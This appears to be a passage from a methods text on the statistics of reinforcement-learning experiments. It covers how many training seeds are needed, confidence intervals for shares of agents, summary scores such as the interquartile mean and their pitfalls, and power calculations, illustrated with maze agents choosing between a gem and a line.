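In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 were enough for an accurate estimate of the mean. These numbers are not a general rule, even for this task. If 5% of agents fail, 20 runs contain no failure 36% of the time, and 30 runs contain none 21% of the time. An experimenter would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

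How a test ends can also hide bad agents. When Patterson and colleagues trained another algorithm on the car task and ended episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the scores were much better and varied far less, because the cutoff limits how badly an agent can do. A preference rate is also bounded. If 95% of agents always go to the gem and 5% never do, the average preference rate is 95%, but ten agents will usually all score 100%. Their standard deviation is then zero, so the t interval and the bootstrap both range from 100% to 100%.

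### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how confidence intervals narrow as researchers add seeds. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots earn reward while staying within a budget for unsafe behavior. It is fast enough that they could train 20 seeds of each of eight algorithms on eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. They divided half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score by the mean score, and averaged the result over algorithms and over reward and safety.

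Averaged over the tasks, this half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Tomilin and colleagues consider the gains from more seeds small on most tasks, although they use ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest. It was still around 30% on the hardest tasks with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

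With the spread between agents held fixed, the half-width of a 95% t interval is 9.0 standard deviations with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The steep early drop comes mostly from a smaller penalty for not knowing the spread, and it isn't evidence that five seeds are enough. Going from five to ten still narrows the interval by more than 40%.

On two tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and a robot pushing a block, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the next 17 varied more. A researcher could not have known this from the three-seed interval alone. Chance agreement like this is common, since the sample standard deviation of three normally distributed scores is less than half the true value in 22% of experiments.

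The percentages from CRAX are relative to the mean, so they don't apply well to condition differences, whose mean can be near zero. The ten agents in the earlier mixed-model example had a mean condition difference of 10 points, with an interval extending 22 points to either side, or more than 200% of the mean. For differences, the width in percentage points is more informative.

### The share of seeds that show a behavior

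An average preference rate can't show whether "most agents trained this way go to the gem", because that is a claim about the number of agents. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, report both counts of agents and averages. In one of their experiments, an agent moves around a small grid and treats a simulated patient, whose symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited certain squares in the right order. They trained each type of agent with 50 seeds and tested each trained agent in 50 episodes.

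One simple type of agent had no memory of the squares it had visited. It caused recovery in 42.2% of the 2,500 test episodes, but 50% of the seeds did so in most of their episodes. Neither percentage can be calculated from the other.

Counting seeds requires a rule for when an agent shows the behavior. Corazza and colleagues counted a seed if its success rate, smoothed over recent tests, was above one half. Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated a preference rate of 80% as a full preference, and by that rule four of the five invented agents prefer the gem. It is best to set the threshold before looking at the results. Corazza and colleagues also trained 50 seeds of an agent that could see the last four observations. In the last 20 of 501 tests during training, 39 of the 50 fell at least once from a success rate of 90% or more to 20% or less. Whether a seed counted could therefore depend on when training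 stopped, so it is best to test more than one checkpoint.

The count then needs its own interval. If the agents from all five seeds prefer the gem, the usual standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero, and every bootstrap resample contains only agents that prefer it. Both methods give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though another seed might produce an agent that behaves differently.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true shares that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If a share p of the procedure's agents prefer the gem, five independent seeds all prefer it with probability p⁵. The lower end of the 95% interval is the p at which this probability is 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/5), or about 48%. So even when all five seeds prefer the gem, the interval still includes the possibility that slightly fewer than half of the procedure's agents do.

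The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation and solves for the shares that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with each share's own standard error. For n seeds with an observed share p̂, and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

When all n seeds agree, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), or 57% for five seeds. The exact interval contains the true share in at least 95% of experiments and often in more, so it tends to be too wide. The Wilson interval contains it in close to 95% on average, but in fewer when the true share is at some values near 0 or 100%. The exact interval is therefore the more cautious choice when there are few seeds and they all agree. The gap between the two intervals shrinks as seeds are added and is gone by 50.

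Corazza and colleagues use Wilson intervals for shares of seeds and bootstrap intervals for average scores. With their method, which tracks the squares the agent has visited, all 50 seeds brought about recovery in most of their episodes. The interval for the probability that a new seed would do the same is 92.9% to 100%. With a neural network that saw only the current observation, none of the 50 seeds did so, and the interval is 0% to 7.1%.

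Papers often describe a behavior as "consistent across seeds". Even when every seed agrees, what we can conclude from this depends on how many seeds were run.

| Seeds, all in agreement | Exact lower bound | Wilson lower bound | What "consistent across seeds" can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 44% | The behavior is not rare |
| 5 | 48% | 57% | Probably a majority of agents show it |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | At least about two in three agents show it |
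| 20 | 83% | 84% | At least about four in five agents show it |
| 50 | 93% | 93% | At least about nine in ten agents show it |

By the exact interval, at least six seeds must all agree to support the claim that a majority of seeds would show the behavior, and at least 36 must all agree to support the claim that nine in ten or more would. A single exception weakens the claim considerably. In the invented example, where four of five seeds prefer the gem, the exact interval for the share runs from 28% to 99.5%.

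Langosco and colleagues claim consistency without giving the number of seeds, so a reader can't tell which row of the table applies. If they used three, the result would be compatible with a procedure where most agents do something else.

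## Summary scores and what they hide

Papers that compare training procedures usually test them on dozens of tasks and then reduce the results to one number per procedure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much that number depends on which training runs went into it. They recommended better summaries, which many researchers now use. They designed these to compare how well agents perform, and not all of them work for comparing what agents prefer.

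### A hundred runs on each of 26 games

Their main case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which an agent may train for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale them:

normalized score = (agent − random agent) ÷ (average human − random agent).

An agent's normalized score is 0 if it plays no better than chance and 1 if it matches the average human. Published papers usually averaged an agent's normalized scores within each game and reported the median of the 26 game averages. Most used three or five runs per game.

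Agarwal and colleagues trained five recent algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. To simulate repeating the experiment, they drew 100,000 smaller sets of runs from this pool and calculated the median for each set. Including an extra version of one algorithm and a second batch of runs for another, the study took 18,200 training runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

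The medians varied so much that published rankings could easily be wrong. For example, DER may be better than OTR, although the published numbers put OTR ahead. With few runs, the median was also biased, meaning it was wrong on average. SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed from its expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a version of DrQ.

The median on this benchmark required closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they could reliably detect a 25% improvement with 25 runs and a 10% improvement with 100. When they left the copy unchanged, the two medians could still differ by 20% with 100 runs each.

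Some reported gains came from the way papers scored their runs. The CURL paper used the best of ten evaluations during training, and the best of ten noisy measurements is usually well above the true value. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's reported result. The SUNRISE algorithm owed much of its apparent lead to choosing the best of eight settings separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced much of that lead by giving DER a setting that did nothing and choosing its best value for each game.

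Similar problems appear on other benchmarks. In a comparison on Procgen, with ten runs on each of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40% to 50% chance. On a set of six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were supposed to improve on.

Two algorithms can differ even when there is no clear evidence of a difference. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant, but it became significant with more runs. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals for the size of a difference instead of labeling it "significant" or "not significant".

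### The recommended tools

Agarwal and colleagues released rliable, a software library that calculates the summaries they recommend. The invented scores below show how each summary works. They are for twelve agents produced by one algorithm, four for each of three games.

| Game | Normalized scores of the four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.675 |
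| C | 1.2, 1.5, 4.0, 5.3 | 3.0 |

The mean of all twelve scores is 1.29, which suggests that the algorithm beats the average human, although it scores below the average human in two of the three games. Real benchmarks have the same problem. Two algorithms scored above 50 on the Atari game James Bond, which alone adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games. The median of the three game averages is 0.675, which is game B's average, and it would not change if every agent scored zero on game A.

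**Interquartile mean.** The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the scores. Sort all K scores from lowest to highest, let k be K/4 rounded down, and average what remains after dropping k scores from each end:

IQM = [x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍K₋ₖ₎] ÷ (K − 2k).

Here K is 12 and k is 3, so the IQM is the mean of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2, which is 0.70. Changing the 5.3 to 500 would not change the IQM. The IQM is less robust than the median, which can withstand outliers in almost half of the scores, but it uses more of the data, so it is more precise. On Atari 100k, the expected IQM of SPR with 3 runs differed from its value with 100 runs by 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the median. If scores are normally distributed, with no outliers to drop, the ordinary mean is more precise than the IQM.

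The IQM also changes how much each game counts. In the example, it includes all four runs from game B but only one each from A and C, so it mostly reflects performance on the game of medium difficulty.

**Stratified bootstrap interval.** This is the percentile bootstrap, with the runs of each game resampled separately. Each round draws four scores with replacement from game A, four from B and four from C, and calculates the IQM of the twelve. One round might draw 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from A, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 from B, and 1.2, 1.2, 1.5 and 5.3 from C, which gives an IQM of 0.73. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of all the rounds:

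[IQM\*₂.₅, IQM\*₉₇.₅],

which is 0.62 to 1.18 in this example.

Resampling by game prevents chance from giving one game more weight than another. It also pools data across games, so three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 scores (Agarwal and Castro 2021, *RLiable*). In tests on Atari 100k, intervals for summaries across all games were close to their intended accuracy with 5 to 10 runs per game, whereas intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. With three runs per game, even the pooled intervals were too narrow.

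The interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the training on the same games. Resampling the games as well, to estimate what would happen on a different set of games, gave much wider intervals.

**Performance profile.** A profile plots the share of all runs that score above a threshold τ, for every value of τ. With M games and N runs per game, it is

F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) ÷ (M × N).

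In the example, F is 7/12 at τ = 0.5, 4/12 at τ = 1 and 2/12 at τ = 2. The curve crosses one half at the median of the runs, and the area under it is the mean if no score is negative. One run, however extreme, can move the curve by at most 1/12 at any threshold. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, the first algorithm is better by any of these summaries. In practice the curves usually cross, so Agarwal and colleagues also recommend single-number summaries.

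**Optimality gap.** This is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

gap = mean of max(0, γ − x).

Game A contributes shortfalls of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, game B contributes 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and game C contributes none, so the gap is 4.5/12, or 0.375. A run that far exceeds the target counts the same as one that just reaches it, but low scores count in full. The gap makes sense only if improvement beyond the target hardly matters.

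**Probability of improvement.** This is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen game. For one game, compare every run of X with every run of Y, counting a tie as half a win:

P(X > Y) = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of pairs).

Suppose Y scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on game B. X wins 11 of the 16 pairs and ties one, so its probability is 11.5/16, or 0.72. If the probabilities for games A and C were 0.50 and 0.40, the average would be 0.54. Only the order of the scores matters, so outliers have little influence, and X gets a probability of 1 whether it beats Y by 1% or by 100% on every run.

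### How recent papers use the advice

These tools are now in normal use. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the IQM, the performance profile and the probability of improvement. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports all three with stratified bootstrap intervals. However, it still treats methods as different at the 5% level when their intervals do not overlap, which is the kind of yes-or-no verdict that Agarwal and colleagues discourage.

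The interquartile mean (IQM) is the most widely used of these summary scores, but some papers apply it in a way that changes its meaning. Agarwal and colleagues pooled runs from many games, so the scores they dropped came largely from the easiest and hardest games. Other papers take the IQM over the seeds of a single task, which drops the scores of the best and worst agents.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses reward hacking, where an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function instead of doing what its designers intended. The researchers first ran three seeds per method, then added six more in each of four environments to check that their results were not due to chance. This improves on common practice, but with nine seeds, the interquartile mean (IQM) drops the two lowest and two highest scores, so it would not show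 that a method had failed badly in two runs.

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trims the seeds separately at each step of the learning curve. The dropped agents can differ from one step to the next, so the curve may not follow the same group of agents throughout.

*SUN* (2026) shows how much the choice of summary can matter. It compares several methods on tasks that include simulated mazes, using the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap. The same method ranks first on all four. Another version of that method ranks second by the IQM but fifth by one of the medians, because some of its seeds fail completely on the two hardest mazes and the IQM drops them. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer the IQM, which describes typical performance. Someone who had to rely on a single training run might draw the opposite conclusion. *SUN* also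 reports the scores for each environment, so readers can check.

All of these papers cite Agarwal and colleagues, so they can't tell us how many others still report a bare average of three runs.

### When the dropped seeds matter most

Suppose a researcher trains eight agents with the same procedure and offers each one a gem and a line. Six have a preference rate of 0.9 for the gem, and two have a rate of 0.1. The mean is 0.7. To find the IQM, the researcher drops the two lowest rates, both 0.1, and the two highest, then averages the remaining four to get 0.9.

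The IQM leaves out the two agents that pursue the other object. The mean falls when they are included, but it is also misleading because no agent has a rate near 0.7. A safety researcher would want to know if a quarter of a procedure's agents pursue something else.

Training more agents doesn't stop the interquartile mean (IQM) from hiding a minority of agents that behave differently. If up to a quarter of a procedure's agents have a rate of 0.1 and the rest have a rate of 0.9, the true IQM is 0.9, the same as if every agent had a rate of 0.9.

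Comparisons between test conditions can fail in the same way. If six of the eight agents behave identically in both conditions and the other two go to the gem 80 percentage points less often in the second, the mean difference is −20 points and the IQM of the differences is zero.

Patterson and colleagues object to the IQM for similar reasons. They found rare, catastrophic failures of the DQN algorithm in nearly every environment they tested. In a spacecraft-landing game, some agents flew off into space until the episode ended. In a gridworld with a cliff, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They argue that dropping these agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They would use the IQM mainly across collections of environments, where a few trivial or impossible games can distort an average, and they report that its designers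 intended this use.

They give similar advice on discarding runs. Scientists who test rats in mazes often exclude animals that perform badly, because they have identified genes that cause the poor performance. Reinforcement learning has no comparable explanation for a bad seed. If an agent's training breaks down, researchers should find out why instead of rerunning it with another seed.

One defense of the IQM is that it measures typical performance, which takes fewer runs to estimate than the mean. In the earlier example of DQN agents that fail about 5% of the time, most samples of ten runs overestimate the mean. Their IQM is about right, because the true IQM also excludes the failures. Ten runs can therefore give a good estimate of how a typical agent performs, whereas estimating the true mean takes several times as many.

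This defense works for comparing algorithms across many games. It is much weaker for a test of goals, where the question is often whether all agents trained this way have the same goal. The IQM also doesn't necessarily need fewer runs. For the eight agents above, the bootstrap interval is about 0.4 to 0.9 for the mean and 0.3 to 0.9 for the IQM. The IQM's interval is wider because the two unusual agents make up exactly a quarter of the sample. If a resample includes a third one, the IQM falls by 0.2, but the mean falls by only 0.1.

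Some of the other tools are better suited to preferences. The performance profile of the eight agents stays at 75% for every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agents form two groups with none in between. If all eight agents had a rate of 0.7, the mean would be the same, but the profile would drop from 100% to zero at 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest two less well-known summaries, the mean of the lowest quarter of runs and the share of runs above a fixed threshold. The first is 0.1 here and covers the low runs that the IQM drops. For preference rates, the second is the share of seeds that show a behavior.

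When scores can't exceed 1 and the target is 1, the optimality gap is just 1 minus the mean, so it adds no information. It would also treat a rate of 100% as the ideal, even though preferring gems is no better or worse than preferring lines.

The probability of improvement can compare the agents of two training procedures, but it is a poor choice for comparing one set of agents under two conditions. In the earlier example, five agents have rates of 95, 90, 90, 85 and 50%, which fall by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points when the line turns green. The probability that a red-line rate beats a green-line rate is only 0.68, because the formula also compares different agents with each other. The share of agents whose own rate fell, which compares each agent only with itself, is 100%.

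### Averaging over test conditions

A researcher who tests agents with many objects might also average over the conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does something similar with modified versions of Atari games. It averages the scores from each game's modified versions, then takes the IQM over all games and seeds, so that games with more versions don't count for more. This makes sense for measuring performance, because a higher score is better in every version.

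Preferences can point in opposite directions, so averaging them can make them disappear. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Gem rate with a red line | Gem rate with a green line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging over conditions makes all three agents look indifferent, although agents 1 and 2 have strong preferences that depend on the line's color. Averaging over agents hides the effect of color, which changes two agents' rates by 80 points each. The IQM would not help, since all the averages are the same.

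The stratified bootstrap can also understate the standard error of an average over conditions when the same agents are tested in every condition. On Atari, every score comes from a separately trained agent, so three runs on each of 26 games are 78 independent training runs. If a researcher instead tests three maze agents in 26 conditions, the 78 preference rates come from just three training runs. Suppose agents differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 and each agent's deviation is the same in every condition. The true standard error of the overall average is 0.3/√3, or 0.17, but resampling each condition separately would give about 0.03. To avoid this pseudoreplication, each bootstrap round should draw whole agents, with all their conditions.

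Unlike game scores, preference rates don't need normalizing, because a rate of 0.6 already means the same thing in every condition. Normalizing can also do harm, because the result depends on the reference. When Procgen papers divided scores by those of a standard algorithm, a few games dominated the mean, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend scaling between each game's minimum and maximum instead. Patterson and colleagues also warn that ratios can be sensitive to the size of the numbers. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles a preference rate, while a rise from 45% to 47% barely changes the ratio, but both add two episodes per hundred.

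### Plotting every seed

The safest way to report a goal test is to plot every agent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did in scatter plots with 100 agents per panel. Readers can then see whether the agents form one group or two, and how many are in each.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on a yellow line, then made them choose between a red and a green line. Their plots show that agents that preferred red had become somewhat worse at navigating, while those that preferred green had not. The researchers suggest that the colors of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent may be responsible. Reporting only that the agents split about evenly would have hidden this difference, which is a possible reason to doubt that the two groups differ only in the color they prefer.

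Plotting every agent also means that the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which feature of the distribution matters, as they do when choosing the mean, the IQM or the share above a threshold. For DQN on the underpowered-car task, Patterson and colleagues found a mean final return of about −425 over 1,000 agents. The most likely result was about −450, and some agents got about −250, a better group that can't be seen from the mean alone.

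For two test conditions, a plot can connect each agent's two rates with a line. The slopes show whether the agents' rates all moved in the same direction or some rose while others fell. This is easy to read with eight or ten agents, but with a hundred, a scatter plot of one rate against the other is clearer. Agents that don't respond to the change lie on its diagonal.

Plots become impractical when there are many conditions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed 14 panels for one set of agents, and it is hard to follow a single agent from one panel to the next. It helps to publish the numbers too, as Agarwal and colleagues did for their individual runs. A table with one row per seed and one column per condition is small enough for an appendix and lets readers calculate any summary the researchers left out.

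## How many training runs a comparison needs

Before training any agents, an experimenter can estimate how many seeds a comparison needs. The estimate depends on the false-positive rate, the power, the size of the difference to detect, and the standard deviation of the agents' scores across seeds.

### The power formula

Suppose a researcher trains n agents with each of two procedures and compares their average preference rates. If the rates have a spread of σ in both groups, each average has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between the averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is

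SE = σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% false-positive rate, an observed difference counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences vary around the true difference Δ, and 80% of them are larger than Δ − 0.84 × SE. The experiment therefore has 80% power when Δ − 0.84 × SE equals 1.96 × SE, or

Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of seeds per group:

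n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

With a spread of 0.3 and a difference of 0.2, n comes to 35.3, so the researcher needs 36 agents per group, or 72 in total. A t-test needs 37 per group because it has to estimate the spread from the same data. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 142 agents per group. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires about a third more agents.

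With only five agents per group, the power to detect the difference of 0.2 is about 15%. The few experiments that detect it will also overestimate it. If the measured spread is 0.3, the comparison reaches significance only when the observed difference exceeds 0.44, more than twice the true one.

Testing the same agents in two conditions is cheaper. Each agent then provides one condition difference, and the standard error is σ/√n, where σ is now the spread of those differences. The factor of 2 drops out:

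n ≈ 7.85 × (σ/Δ)².

With the same values of 0.3 and 0.2, this gives 17.7 seeds. Using a t-test to account for the small sample raises that to about 20, so the researcher trains 20 agents instead of 72.

The number of training runs this design saves depends on how strongly an agent's rates in the two conditions are correlated. If the rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each condition and a correlation of 0.5, their differences also have a standard deviation of 0.3. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the differences falls to 0.13 and the researcher needs six agents. With no correlation, it rises to 0.42 and the researcher needs about 38.

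A researcher who has no estimate of the standard deviation can plan for the worst case. Preference rates lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, which happens when half of the agents always go to the gem and the rest never do. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups with that standard deviation takes about 99 agents per group.

### Two-point gains in language models

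In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (also titled *What Broke & Why*), Verma (2026) applies the formula to language models trained with reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs. Verma measured a spread of about 5 percentage points between seeds.

| Gain to detect | Seeds per group | Training runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 |
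| 2 points | 99 | 198 |

Many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. Verma admits that most of the book's own 2-point gains don't meet this standard either.

The 5-point spread comes from one author's runs, but it is close to the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in their three Greek-reasoning runs. According to one caption in the book, a 5-point gain is defensible with three seeds, but the formula gives 16.

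Reducing the spread is an alternative to adding seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, models in a 4-bit number format had about a third of the spread of models in a 16-bit format, which cut the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. The required number of seeds is proportional to the square of the spread, so cutting the spread to a third cuts the seed count to about a ninth. This works well for comparing two reward functions. It is less useful in a goal test, because a change that makes agents more alike also changes the training procedure, and the result then applies only to the new procedure.

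### How six tests behave with few seeds

The formula assumes that the test produces false positives at its stated rate. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, checked this for six tests by simulation. They drew two groups of scores from normal, skewed or two-peaked distributions with the same center, applied each test at the 5% level, and counted how often it reported a difference over 1,000 repetitions. They also used real scores from 192 training runs each of soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) on HalfCheetah.

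| Test | How it works | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | Compares means, assuming equal spreads | Near 5% for normal scores, about 10% when one group's scores are skewed |
| Welch's t-test | Compares means without assuming equal spreads | The same pattern, always slightly lower |
| Mann–Whitney test | Compares the ranks of the scores | Above 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spreads, and worse with more seeds if only one group is skewed |
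| t-test on ranks | Applies a t-test to the ranks | Like Mann–Whitney, and also too high with fewer than 5 seeds |
| Bootstrap | Checks whether a bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero | Far too high below about 40 seeds |
| Permutation test | Reshuffles which scores belong to which group | Too high with fewer than 5 seeds |

Rank-based tests did worst when the two groups had differently shaped distributions, though textbooks often recommend them for scores that aren't normally distributed. Goal tests can easily produce such differences in shape. For example, one procedure's agents may all go to the gem about 70% of the time, while another's fall into two clusters with different rates.

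Colas and colleagues then shifted one group by a known amount to measure power. The table gives their results for Welch's test with normally distributed scores. The last column is the exact number of seeds per group needed for 80% power.

| Difference ÷ spread | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 20 seeds | 50 seeds | 100 seeds | Needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% | 69% | 94% | 64 |
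| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% | | | 17 |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | | | | 6 |

The paper recommends about 100, 20, and 5 to 10 seeds for the three rows. These are round numbers because its simulations covered only a few sample sizes.

With few seeds, the bootstrap detects more differences than Welch's test, but it also produces many false positives, so its extra detections can't be trusted. With three seeds per group and a true difference of half the spread, it detected a difference in 23% of experiments, compared with 5% for Welch's test.

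*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), an earlier paper by the same team, found similar problems in real training runs. Welch's test gave p = 0.031 when the team compared two groups of five runs, even though both groups used the same implementation of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The team also repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm at random into two groups to measure how often the tests gave false positives. With five runs per group, the false-positive rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's test and about 10% for the bootstrap.

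Both papers recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 1%, to keep the real false-positive rate below 5% when scores aren't normally distributed. At 1%, the 15.7 in the formula becomes 23.4, so the comparison needs about 50% more seeds. When the same agents play both conditions, a one-sample t-test on their score differences replaces Welch's test.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

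The spread is the hardest number to know in advance, and Colas and colleagues (2018) recommend measuring it in a small pilot experiment. As an example, they compared two variants of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five runs of each gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with spreads of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs per variant had 49% power to detect a difference of this size and that ten would have 81%. With ten runs of each, they got p = 0.0037.

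Ten runs are enough only for the one-sided test used in this calculation, which tests for a difference in a single direction. The usual two-sided test needs 13.

The target difference also came from the pilot. This is risky because the pilot difference of 1,382 had a standard error of about 745, so the true difference could have been near zero or twice as large. Choosing the smallest difference that would change the conclusion is safer and requires no pilot.

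A small pilot also gives an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation. In an example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 seeds per group with their one-sided test. If a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the researcher will calculate that 7 seeds per group are enough, and the experiment will miss the difference more than half of the time. For normally distributed scores, about one five-run pilot in six underestimates the standard deviation by at least that much.

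They advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and then training more seeds than the calculation requires. A 20-run pilot underestimates the spread by 40% or more only about once in 200 pilots. But the example where each agent plays both conditions used only 20 runs in total, so this advice suits only cheap training runs. When runs are expensive, the researcher can run a pilot of five and multiply the measured spread by 1.56. The result is above the true spread in 80% of five-run pilots, but using it raises the seed count by a factor of 2.4.

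### The smallest p-value a design allows

With very few seeds, some tests can't reach the 5% level however strong the effect is. The sign test, for example, counts how many agents changed in each direction between two conditions. If the condition has no effect, each agent is as likely to go up as down, so five agents all change in the same direction with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

Five seeds in perfect agreement therefore fall just short of significance, and the smallest usable number is six.

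The permutation test has a similar limit for two separately trained groups. It compares the observed difference with the differences from every other way of dividing the same scores into two groups. According to *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023), two groups of N scores have at most ½ × C(2N, N) distinct values of this difference, where C(2N, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from 2N. With three scores in each group, there are at most 10 values, so p is at least 0.1 even if every agent in one group outscores every agent in the other.

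| Seeds (per group for the permutation test) | Sign test, all agents agree | Permutation test, groups fully separate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

In the 2019 simulations, the permutation test with three seeds per group found a difference at the 5% level in 12% of experiments with a small true difference, although this limit should make that impossible. The test probably left out the observed arrangement when counting how many were at least as extreme. The most extreme of the 10 arrangements would then count as significant, and chance alone produces it 10% of the time, close to the 12% observed. Mathieu and colleagues always include the observed arrangement for this reason.

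A t-test can give p-values below these limits because it assumes normally distributed scores. For the five agents whose rates fell by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points, it gives p ≈ 0.0001, compared with 0.0625 for the sign test. Nearly all of that difference comes from assuming that a sixth agent would be like the other five, which five agents can't confirm.

The minimum number of seeds is also not enough for good power. Suppose 90% of a procedure's agents go to the gem less often when the line turns green. With six seeds, the sign test detects the effect only if all six agents show it, which happens 53% of the time. At least 80% power requires 12 seeds, because with 12 the result can be significant despite two exceptions.

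### Behaviors that few agents show

Some safety questions are about whether a training procedure ever produces a certain kind of agent. If a share p of agents show a behavior, n seeds all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the researcher needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a behavior found in 1 seed in 500, this is about 1,500 seeds. A hundred seeds would miss it 82% of the time.

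Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw a strong preference for a white gem in one agent out of 512, but a single case is not enough to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. If the rate is exactly 1 in 512, another batch of 512 agents would contain no such agent 37% of the time.

Showing that a change in training makes a behavior rarer takes more seeds still. For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance in each group is p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

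n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Cutting the share of agents with an unwanted preference from 10% to 5% would be a worthwhile improvement, but detecting it takes about 432 agents per group. Training that many is feasible when the agents learn to reach a gem or a line in a small maze, but in few other settings.

### Seeds, episodes and the cost of a run

An experimenter with a fixed budget can train more agents or test each one for longer. In the earlier case, the agents' responses to a condition have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the episode variance is 0.12.

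| Design | Test episodes in total | Standard error of the average difference | Power to detect a difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, 10,000 episodes per condition | 200,000 | 0.095 | Just under 50% |
| 20 seeds, 50 episodes per condition | 2,000 | 0.069 | Just under 80% |

The design with 20 seeds is better even though it uses a hundredth of the episodes.

The best number of episodes depends on their price. If one training run costs as much as R episodes, the variance for a given budget is lowest with about

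m = √(R × W/D)

episodes per condition, where W is the episode variance and D is the variance of the agents' responses. If R is 1,000, which is plausible when each episode is a long task for a language model, this gives about 37 episodes. If R is 100,000, it gives 365.

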